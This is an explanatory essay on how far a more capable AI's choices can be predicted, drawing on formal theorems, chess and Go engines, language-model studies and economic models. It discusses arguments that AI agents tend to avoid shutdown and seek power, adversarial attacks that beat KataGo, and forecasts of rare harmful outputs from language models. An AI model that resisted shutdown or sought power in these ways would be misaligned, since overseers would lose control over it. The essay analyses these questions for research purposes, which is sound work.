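| Treatment | Higher pressure, recovers | Higher pressure, stays ill | Lower pressure, recovers | Lower pressure, stays ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
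| B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Treatment B cures 60 patients and treatment A cures 40, so the AI prefers B. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the higher blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

B may not be the right answer, even though it cured everyone with higher blood pressure. The other 60 of the 100 patients had lower blood pressure, and the data do not show what would have happened to them if a drug had raised it. They may differ from the rest in some hidden way, such as general fitness, that affects both blood pressure and the chance of recovery. The AI's past decisions do not reveal what it believes would happen to these 60 people.

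The analyst can still work out the limits. With B, the AI must expect at least the 40 recoveries already seen among people with higher blood pressure, and at most 100, if it believes B would also cure the other 60. With A, it must expect between 20 and 80. The *preference gap* is the advantage the AI expects from one decision over another. The gap in favour of B could be as low as 40 − 80 = −40 patients per hundred or as high as 100 − 20 = +80, which is −0.4 to 0.8 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1. Since this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the analyst cannot rule out either treatment.

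Neither possibility is far-fetched, since Bellot and colleagues give two simple internal models that both fit the table perfectly. In one, the AI expects B to cure 80% of the patients on the second drug and A to cure 20%. In the other, it expects B to cure 40% and A to cure 80%. An analyst could watch the system treat a million patients in the original hospital without learning which model it has.

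An AI is *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the analyst can rule out at least one decision whatever internal model the AI has, as long as the model fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the analyst can rule out every decision except one. Under the paper's theorem, the analyst in this simple case can rule out A if B's lead among patients with higher blood pressure is larger than the number of patients with lower blood pressure. In the table the lead is 20 and the number is 60, so this condition isn't met. If instead 90 patients in every hundred had higher blood pressure, and B cured 60 of them while A cured 30, the lead would be 30 and the number 10, and the analyst could be sure that the AI would choose B. This is an action prediction, and the analyst doesn't need any medical knowledge to make it.

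Other theorems in the paper show that watching the AI in several environments narrows the range. They also show that if the analyst and the AI know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, not how, the analyst can't rule out any decision. Smaller departures from the assumptions widen the range less. If the AI's internal model is slightly wrong about the original hospital, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI is really pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical test at least 90% of the time when the test shows recovery, the limit falls to −0.64. With no known connection between the AI's goal and the test, the limit falls to −1, and the data are useless for predicting the AI's choice.

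Bellot and colleagues also prove that an AI's behaviour alone can never establish whether it intends to be fair. Intending to be fair here means believing that a patient from a different group would have done just as well.

These limits would apply equally to a junior doctor, so they don't come from the AI being smarter than the analyst. If anything, greater competence helps the analyst, who can use the fact that a competent system is more likely to be right about its original environment. However, the paper assumes that the analyst already has a complete list of the possible decisions. The theorems therefore don't address the sceptics' main worry, which is that a far more capable system would choose a treatment that is not on the list. The theorems also cover only what an analyst can learn by watching from outside. Researchers who could read the AI's internal model directly would not face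 the same limits.

### Do most goals lead to power?

The medical example also requires the analyst to know roughly what the AI is trying to achieve. Perhaps nobody will know this about a future system. Some researchers think analysts could still predict certain kinds of action that would help with almost any goal. The aims of such actions are called *convergent instrumental goals*, and the usual examples are staying in operation and acquiring money or computing power. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. People could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

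*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem on this subject. In a toy example of the idea, a robot in a corridor can turn left into the garage or right into a hall that leads to the kitchen and the garden. Once it reaches the garage, kitchen or garden, it stays there. The rewards in these three places are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the robot's goal is to end up in the place with the highest reward. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal two times in three.

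An analyst who knew nothing else about the robot could predict "right" with 67% confidence. Over many such robots, her Brier score would be about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 50%. If the hall led to 99 places instead of two, the robot would turn right 99% of the time, and predicting "right" with 99% confidence would give her a score of about 0.01.

The theorem itself does not require random rewards. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three places in six ways. The garage gets the 3 in two of these arrangements, so turning right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that always choose optimally in a world with finitely many states. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after a second, and no other action leads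 to any of the same places. Then, whatever the rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

They define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could get from its position by acting perfectly. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the garage gives an average reward of 1/2, and the better of the kitchen and the garden gives 2/3. This average reward of 2/3 is a different quantity from the two-in-three chance of turning right, although the numbers match here.

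Being shut down is like going to the garage, since it leaves an agent with only one future. The theorem therefore implies that, for most arrangements of rewards, an agent that cares about the long run does better by avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads only to a "game over" screen, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the approach to agents that do not always make the best choice. They also showed that, in one toy world, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the arrangements, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They suggest that in Pac-Man as few as one in a million goals might favour dying immediately.

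However, developers do not choose an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but think it may be hard to avoid the bad ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the objection is much more serious than that. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most arrangements of his values favour some crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. An analyst learns very little from counting the possible goals unless they are about equally likely.

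Thorstad's second example shows how much the count depends on how the modeller describes the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. So either engineers can prevent AI systems from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as nearly the same. Thorstad finds the second option more plausible, but if so, counting states was not a good reason to expect agents to avoid ordinary shutdown either.

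Wanting some power is also very different from taking over the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem supports at most a prediction about which of two options an agent will choose, not about how far it would go or whom it would harm.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reply to the complaint about random goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They agree that training shapes an agent's goals, and consider only goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Many goals fit those rewards equally well and differ only in new situations, which include shutdown if the agent never faced it in training. They show that when such an agent can choose whether to be shut down, most of these goals favour staying on, if the agent gives enough weight to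 the future. This is because the agent can collect rewards from an ordinary state repeatedly, but can enter shutdown only once.

This is the same problem as the patients with lower blood pressure, whose response to the second drug nobody had seen. Bellot and colleagues make no assumption about the unknown part and get a range, while Krakovna and Kramar get a probability by assuming that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Thorstad's objection applies again to that assumption. A person brought up to be honest in small matters is more likely to be honest in large ones than a random draw would suggest, and AI training may or may not generalise in a similar way. The reply therefore answers the claim that training makes the theorem irrelevant, but it does not give forecasters a reliable probability.

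In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about everything the other does, and more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

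In most real choices, each option makes some things possible that the other does not, so neither counts as more powerful in this sense. An AI system might have to choose, for example, between a thousand more computer chips and the support of an influential politician. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. So an analyst can predict that a system will prefer more chips to fewer, if the extra chips are free, but not whether it will prefer chips to political support.

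The prediction becomes stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would include almost everything that any other option could offer. A wrong forecast would also do the most harm in this case, and nobody has observed an example on which to test the prediction.

### Limits that bind any agent

Some limits apply to the agent however capable it is, and analysts can use them without knowing its goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued this in a comment, quoted by Yampolskiy, during the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. Nielsen calls a future predictable whenever people have grounds to think some possibilities more likely than others. Ruling out even a few possibilities is therefore a kind of prediction, and the laws of physics rule out many.

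One of Nielsen's examples was the speed of light. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and he thought it very unlikely that any AI would manage this. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so an AI system on Earth could not steer a vehicle on Mars around a sudden obstacle, no matter how clever it was. It would have to put some of its intelligence in the vehicle.

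Nielsen also pointed out that people can discover new limits in old physics. In 1982, physicists showed that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s. Some encryption systems now depend on this result, because an eavesdropper who intercepts the key will disturb it in a way the users can detect. A far more capable eavesdropper would face the same problem. But it might still find a fault in the equipment or bribe someone to reveal the message, so a secure key does not guarantee that the message will stay secret.

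There are limits on computation too. Nielsen mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous electronic circuit from a very short description of it. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no ordinary computer program can solve every case of this problem efficiently. This limit applies to the system being studied as well as to the analyst. As before, a clever system might find shortcuts for the particular cases it needs to solve.

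Chaos limits the agent's own forecasts. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days. AI Impacts notes that detailed weather simulations predict less accurately than historical averages after about ten days, and argues that even unlimited intelligence could not remove the uncertainty completely. An analyst can therefore infer that a capable system probably will not rely on a plan that works only if it rains in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

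Chaos doesn't put a tight limit on what the system can achieve. A commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it, instead of predicting its path through the most chaotic parts of the table. People likewise cope with the weather mostly by building houses that can withstand many kinds of it. A more capable agent could avoid chaotic situations, or prepare for many outcomes at once, and still reach its goal.

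Nielsen admitted that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions. Physical limits become more useful for prediction when an agent gets close to them. For example, no engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn more than half of that heat into work. A poor designer's engine could have almost any efficiency below 50%. If a far more capable designer wanted to save fuel and cared little about anything else, a forecaster could expect an efficiency close to 50% without knowing what the engine would look like.

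## Chess engines, Go programs and language models: predictions checked against behaviour

In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chess player weaker than Stockfish cannot predict the engine's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Recent experiments quantify the first claim, and chess ratings quantify the second.

### Predicting the winner

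Chess organisations use the Elo system, which converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score per game. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a formula equivalent to this one, where *x* is the stronger player's lead in rating points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400)).

Two equal players have *x* = 0, so each has an expected score of ½. If one player leads by 800 rating points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, about 0.99. Over 100 games that player should score about 99, for example by winning 98 games and drawing two.

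A club player rated 1800 would face such a gap against a grandmaster rated 2600. Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, estimated that the best engines were already above 3200. At that rating, the club player would score about one point against them in 3,000 games. This figure is rough, because ratings are comparable only within a group of players who play each other, and Lai notes that people and engines had played too few official games to link their ratings accurately. But even if the engines' ratings were 300 points too high, the club player would score about one point in 560 games.

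The winner is much harder to predict when the gap in strength is small. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine, by 59 points to 41 in a chess engine championship. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points. A forecast for any single game between them would be only slightly better than a guess.

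The formula uses no information about chess, and Regan notes that people also use it for physical sports. It needs only a record of past results between players who were trying to win. Stockfish has a very long record, but an AI system that had just started a new type of work would have none.

### Predicting the next move

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about an engine's moves without knowing anything about how it plays. Arbital points out that if there are 20 legal moves, giving each a 5% chance guarantees good calibration. How often the engine plays the forecaster's first choice is a more informative test.

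The simplest way to predict a chess engine's move is to guess the move you would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often engines chose the same move as human players. Strong versions of Leela, one of the best engines, matched the human move about 40% of the time, and the highest rate for any version was 46%. Stockfish matched it less often. An amateur who expects a strong version of Leela to play the amateur's own move will therefore be right about 40% of the time.

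The moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 matched those of one strong version of Leela at the same rate, even though a 1900-rated player would beat an 1100-rated player almost every time. This may be because stronger players reach more difficult positions, so the result does not prove that skill is no help in predicting Leela's moves.

Studying the engine helps a lot in predicting its decisions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish 16. They collected 10 million online games, mostly between people, and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. The networks learned to predict these evaluations from the current position alone, without calculating ahead. The researchers tested them on about 60,000 positions from another month's games and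 held a tournament in which Stockfish's rating was 2706.

| Network's size (parameters) | How often it picks Stockfish's move | Its rating | Stockfish's lead | Stockfish's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 69.4% | 2299 | 407 | 0.91 |
| 136 million | 68.5% | 2224 | 482 | 0.94 |
| 9 million | 64.2% | 2007 | 699 | 0.98 |

The last column applies the Elo formula to the ratings. As the gap widens, predictions of the move get slightly worse and predictions of the winner get better, as the Stockfish argument implies. The results are also a small test of the mild unknowability claim, since they show how quickly move predictions get worse. Their accuracy fell by only about five percentage points over almost 300 rating points. Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the networks play the move they predict Stockfish would rate highest, so a network that predicts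 badly also plays badly.

The claim "cannot predict its moves" is therefore too strong for single moves. The best network predicted 69% of moves correctly in test positions that had about 29 options on average. Cats followed a person's gaze to the right container at about the same rate, but with only two options. Predicting a whole game is far harder. If each prediction had an independent 69.4% chance of being right, the network would correctly predict 40 moves in a row about once in two million attempts.

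Some of the smallest network's errors did not matter. In one game against a human, it could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a checkmate in five. Anyone who had predicted the faster checkmate would have been wrong about the move but still right about the likely winner. Other errors lose the game, and a weaker player often can't tell which kind they have made.

The networks did much better on puzzles, which have a known sequence of correct moves. The largest network found the whole sequence in 93.5% of them and Stockfish in 99.1%, so the two must have agreed on every move in at least 92.6%. An engine's moves are easiest to predict when every alternative is clearly worse. Similarly, a civilian could predict which bridge an army will cross if only one is standing, without knowing the general's plans.

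The networks trained on about 530 million positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and nearly 15% of the test positions had also appeared in training. An analyst would rarely have so many examples of a new AI system's choices. The positions came from games played mostly by amateurs, and many such positions have an obvious best move, such as recapturing a queen. The networks might agree with Stockfish less often in positions from its games against other strong engines.

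### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a move that almost no professional would have considered. The program estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about one in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and novel.

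AlphaGo's developers could not have warned Lee Sedol what the program would play. Yampolskiy notes that the makers of Deep Blue and of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, knew that their programs would try to win but not what they would play on each turn.

People often cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol to show that a superhuman system's actions are unpredictable, but the result of the match was also hard to predict. Lee expected to win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1, and he lost 4–1. He had seen the games AlphaGo played against a weaker professional five months earlier, but the program had improved a great deal since then. People now find it easy to predict that an engine will win because they already know how strong it is.

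The commentators' first reaction was reasonable, because there was little public evidence of AlphaGo's strength before the match. As with RandomBlue and Deep Blue, the interpretation of a strange move depends on how strong you think the player is.

In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given about the same low probability as its own move 37. AlphaGo then made a series of errors and lost.

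### Teaching grandmasters to predict AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether people who cannot guess a stronger program's moves can still learn the ideas behind them. The program was AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, and the students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Schut and colleagues first looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people might not have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the continuation it prefers with ones it considers worse. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity that were consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred continuation. They called each pattern a *concept* and applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves at first, could learn it from examples. It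 also had to be new, meaning that it fitted the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games better than the network's activity during human games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Each grandmaster then tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried a similar number of new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the experiment directly measured how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's choices.

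The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and in 24 of 51 (47%) after it. All four improved, one from none out of 12 to five and another only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. The 25% is lower than the amateurs' 40% agreement with Leela because the researchers chose hard positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero had disagreed about the best move.

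In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around Black's king. White could then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

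The grandmaster could see every legal move, so the difficulty was in judging the bishop move, not in thinking of it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes players who named AlphaZero's move and then chose another. The sceptics' first step concerns options that analysts cannot think of, but in chess, analysts can go wrong even when they can see every option.

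The evidence that the lesson worked is suggestive but thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much between concepts imply one of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore much less certain than they report, though it is probably not just luck. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level do that anyway.

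Even after the lesson, world champions missed more than half of AlphaZero's choices. They had help from researchers who could inspect every part of the network, and the concepts they studied had already passed a test of teachability that nearly all the candidates failed. Some of the rejected concepts might have been harder for people to learn.

### When the stronger program loses

Predictions about the winner can also fail. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the neural network's move ratings for any position, but not to the network's internal workings.

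The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then gradually surround it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. This adversary won about 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

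Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because they give each player a single number. Suppose that an amateur beats the adversary in nine games out of ten, and that KataGo beats the amateur in 999 out of 1,000. In the Elo system the odds multiply, so the adversary's odds against KataGo should be 1/9 × 1/999, or about one win in 9,000 games. A forecaster who reasoned this way and gave KataGo a 99% chance of winning each game would have had a Brier score of about 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

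The adversary won partly because, as it planned each move, it used KataGo's own network to predict how KataGo would reply. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which covers only analysts who work without a machine's help. But human experts later learned the ring strategy and, without computer assistance, used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. They needed to predict only that KataGo would fail to detect one particular kind of threat, not its exact moves.

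KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The new version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The extra training took only 8% as much computing power as the defence had.

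They also tried their own defence, with nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. In each round KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against its current adversary, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. The following table gives some of the results from both groups. With more search steps, KataGo calculates more before each move, and about 64 steps are enough to make it superhuman.

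| KataGo's defence | Adversary's strategy | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
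| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

More calculation and the defences both made KataGo harder to beat, but neither removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level Go program with a different type of neural network, and it also lost to rings. They suspect the cause is how these programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds the positions it misjudges. Human novices can learn to defend against the ring in a short lesson.

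In the two-stone trick, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbade.

Before 2022, KataGo's excellent record showed how it performed against people and ordinary programs, but gave forecasters almost no information about how it would perform against opponents trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses. An AI system's excellent record in ordinary use would leave the same gap if criminals or a rival system began to search for its faults.

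After the first ring attack, however, a forecaster might have guessed that the next version of KataGo would also lose to some kind of ring. That guess would have been right for all three defences, even though the rings differed in size and shape. So a forecaster could have predicted the kind of failure fairly well by studying past failures, without being able to play Go at KataGo's level.

### Predicting language models

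Chess and Go have fixed rules and known goals. KataGo cannot refuse to play, negotiate with its opponent or switch to another goal. Language models can take a much wider range of actions, and people are less sure what they will try to do. Studies of these models therefore come closer to the situation that worries the sceptics.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people guess what a model can do. Participants saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and then judged whether it would answer another. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 subjects and types of task. People generalised consistently enough that a computer could predict their guesses, but the models did not always succeed and fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models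 such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

Suppose a firm gives a model a task only if the staff are almost certain it will succeed. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so the staff trust it with only 10 easy tasks, and it completes them all. A stronger model answers difficult questions so well that they trust it with 50 tasks, and it fails at five. The stronger model is more useful, but the staff were worse at predicting it. They probably assumed that, like a human expert, it would rarely fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones.

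This result partly conflicts with the Stockfish argument that a more capable system's success is easier to predict. Greater overall ability makes success more likely on an average task, but users choose the tasks, and their confidence may grow faster than the model's reliability. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models probably fail on different questions, and the size of the effect may have changed.

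A model may be able to predict itself better than people can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models about their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They trained one model to answer these questions about itself, and a second to predict the first from examples of the first model's actual behaviour. The first model usually predicted itself more accurately than the second did, even when the second was more capable overall, as when GPT-4o predicted a version of Llama 3.

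So greater general ability did not make up for a lack of inside information. However, the researchers got good self-predictions only for simple questions, not for more complex tasks. These predictions help only if the model answers honestly, and a better understanding of its own behaviour would also make it easier for the model to deceive.

Developers also want to predict behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. A company might test a model on a few thousand prompts before millions of people start using it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful response. They then studied how the highest probability in a group of prompts grew with the group's size.

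Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The most dangerous of 10 prompts has a 10^(−9) chance of producing the harmful response, the most dangerous of 100 a 10^(−6) chance, and the most dangerous of 1,000 a 10^(−4) chance. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about one in 500, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one in 60. The company can therefore expect harmful responses after the release, although it would almost certainly have seen none if it had tried each of its 1,000 prompts once.

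Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Analysts can use the method without understanding why the model behaves badly or guessing which prompt will cause it, but they must assume that the prompts in real use will resemble the ones in the test. This kind of assumption failed for KataGo, because the adversaries that beat it did not resemble the opponents it had played before.

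In all three studies the gap in capability was small. People could check most of GPT-4's answers, the models that predicted each other had broadly similar abilities, and the analysts could recognise a harmful response. The results might not carry over to a system whose plans the analysts could not evaluate even afterwards. The researchers also tried to predict short answers, whereas models can now make far longer sequences of decisions.

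A new version may also behave differently from the one analysts tested. Suppose one model does equally well on two kinds of coding task, but its successor does much worse on one of them. An analyst who had measured the earlier model perfectly and assumed the next would behave the same way would have wrongly predicted equal performance on both.

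## Economic models of more capable agents

Economists regularly predict the behaviour of companies they could not run. They assume that a company wants something, usually profit, and work out which choice would bring it the most of that. In 2018, for example, the British government began to tax soft drinks that contain 5 grams of sugar or more per 100 millilitres. An economist could have predicted that manufacturers would cut the sugar in many drinks to just under 5 grams, as many did, without knowing how to make a soft drink. She could not have predicted the exact details, such as which sweetener each company would choose.

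This method is attractive for AI because it does not need a long record of past behaviour, which a new system would not have. However, the analyst must identify the system's goals and constraints correctly.

### Friedman's billiard player

The American economist Milton Friedman defended the method in 1953 with the example of an expert billiard player. He argued that you could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he calculates the best angles from complicated formulas. The player doesn't do these calculations, and if you ask how he chooses a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. But if his shots were far from the ones the formulas give, he would not be an expert.

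Friedman thought companies behave as if they had calculated the most profitable price, although few managers solve equations to find it. A company that prices badly loses money and shrinks, while one that prices well grows, even if its managers chose the price out of habit.

Friedman's billiard player is a weaker example of predicting a far more capable system than it seems, because an analyst who has the formulas is better than the player at working out the ideal shot and worse only at hitting the ball. Nobody has formulas for the ideal way to run a drug company, so an economist can make only coarser predictions, like the one about sugar. Friedman's argument about companies also depends on competition, and an AI system with no competitors could waste resources for years without shrinking.

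### Prices that leave no easy profit

A stock market values companies better than almost any single analyst, because it combines the judgements of many traders who lose money when they are wrong. If everyone expected a $100 share to be worth $110 tomorrow, traders would buy it today until the price was close to $110. An economist can therefore predict that such an easy profit will not last. But once the price includes everything traders know, only news will move it much, and she has no idea whether the news will be good or bad, so her forecast of tomorrow's move is little better than a coin toss. Similarly, an amateur chess player can be confident that Stockfish has not left its queen undefended by accident, without knowing what it will play next.

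Even the prediction about easy profits can fail if the analyst overlooks a constraint. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give its own shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, but on the first day 3Com closed at about $82 and Palm at about $95. Many traders noticed the mispricing. To profit from it, they had to borrow Palm shares and sell them, and there were hardly any to borrow.

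### Hanson's machine workers

In September 1998, while the discussion of Vinge's ideas was going on, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced that he had finally done a formal analysis of an economy with machines as intelligent as people. The resulting paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for the economy's output, *Y*:

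*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson's one unusual step is to let *L* include both human workers and machines that can replace them.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise as output per person rises. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until an additional one would earn no more than any other computer. Because people and machine workers are interchangeable in the formula, they earn the same wage, which then falls as fast as the price of computers.

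The effect on growth follows from the same formula. Let *a* be the yearly improvement in technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machines replace workers, the economy's steady growth rate is

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ).

Afterwards, computers do the work that people used to do, so α joins γ:

(*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − β − α − γ).

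Hanson chose values he considered cautious: 1% for *a*, 1.5% for *h*, and exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. With these numbers, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. It grows faster mainly because output no longer depends on the slow growth of the human population.

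Hanson noted that a projection from past growth, separate from the model, put the middle of its range for such a change at around 2025. The model itself contains no information about when machines will be able to do people's jobs.

### A wage that falls from $16 to $1

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $16 an hour and a machine that can do her job equally well costs $16 an hour to run. If the running cost halves every year, it will be $1 an hour after four years. No employer would pay her more than the machine costs, so by then she can earn at most $1 an hour as a bookkeeper. An economist can predict this without understanding how the machine keeps books. She could look for other work, but in Hanson's model machines can do other jobs too.

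She may still avoid poverty if she has investments. If she works 2,000 hours a year, her yearly pay falls from $32,000 to $2,000. But with computer prices halving every year, Hanson's formula implies that the whole economy grows about 31-fold in those four years. If she started with $1,000 a year from investments and kept the same share of the world's capital, they would now pay her about $31,000 a year, and she would be almost as well off as before. A neighbour with no investments would have only the $2,000. The economist Bryan Caplan, who restated Hanson's view more plainly in *What the Future Holds*, also expected people to live well above subsistence while vast numbers of machines earn only enough to keep running.

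The example relies on several assumptions, and the wage could be very different if one of them is false.

| Assumption | What might happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Anyone can copy a machine worker almost for free and run as many as they like | A shortage of chips keeps machine work expensive, so wages stay higher |
| Companies that sell machine work compete | A monopolist charges $15 an hour, and the bookkeeper can still earn nearly $15 |
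| Customers don't care whether a person did the work | Some people earn good wages in jobs that customers want a human to do |
| Owners keep their property | Someone, possibly a machine, takes the bookkeeper's investments |

Hanson worked out one of these cases, in which some customers pay extra for the status of being served by a real person. If human labour kept an exponent of 0.05 for this reason, wages would rise with output again, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

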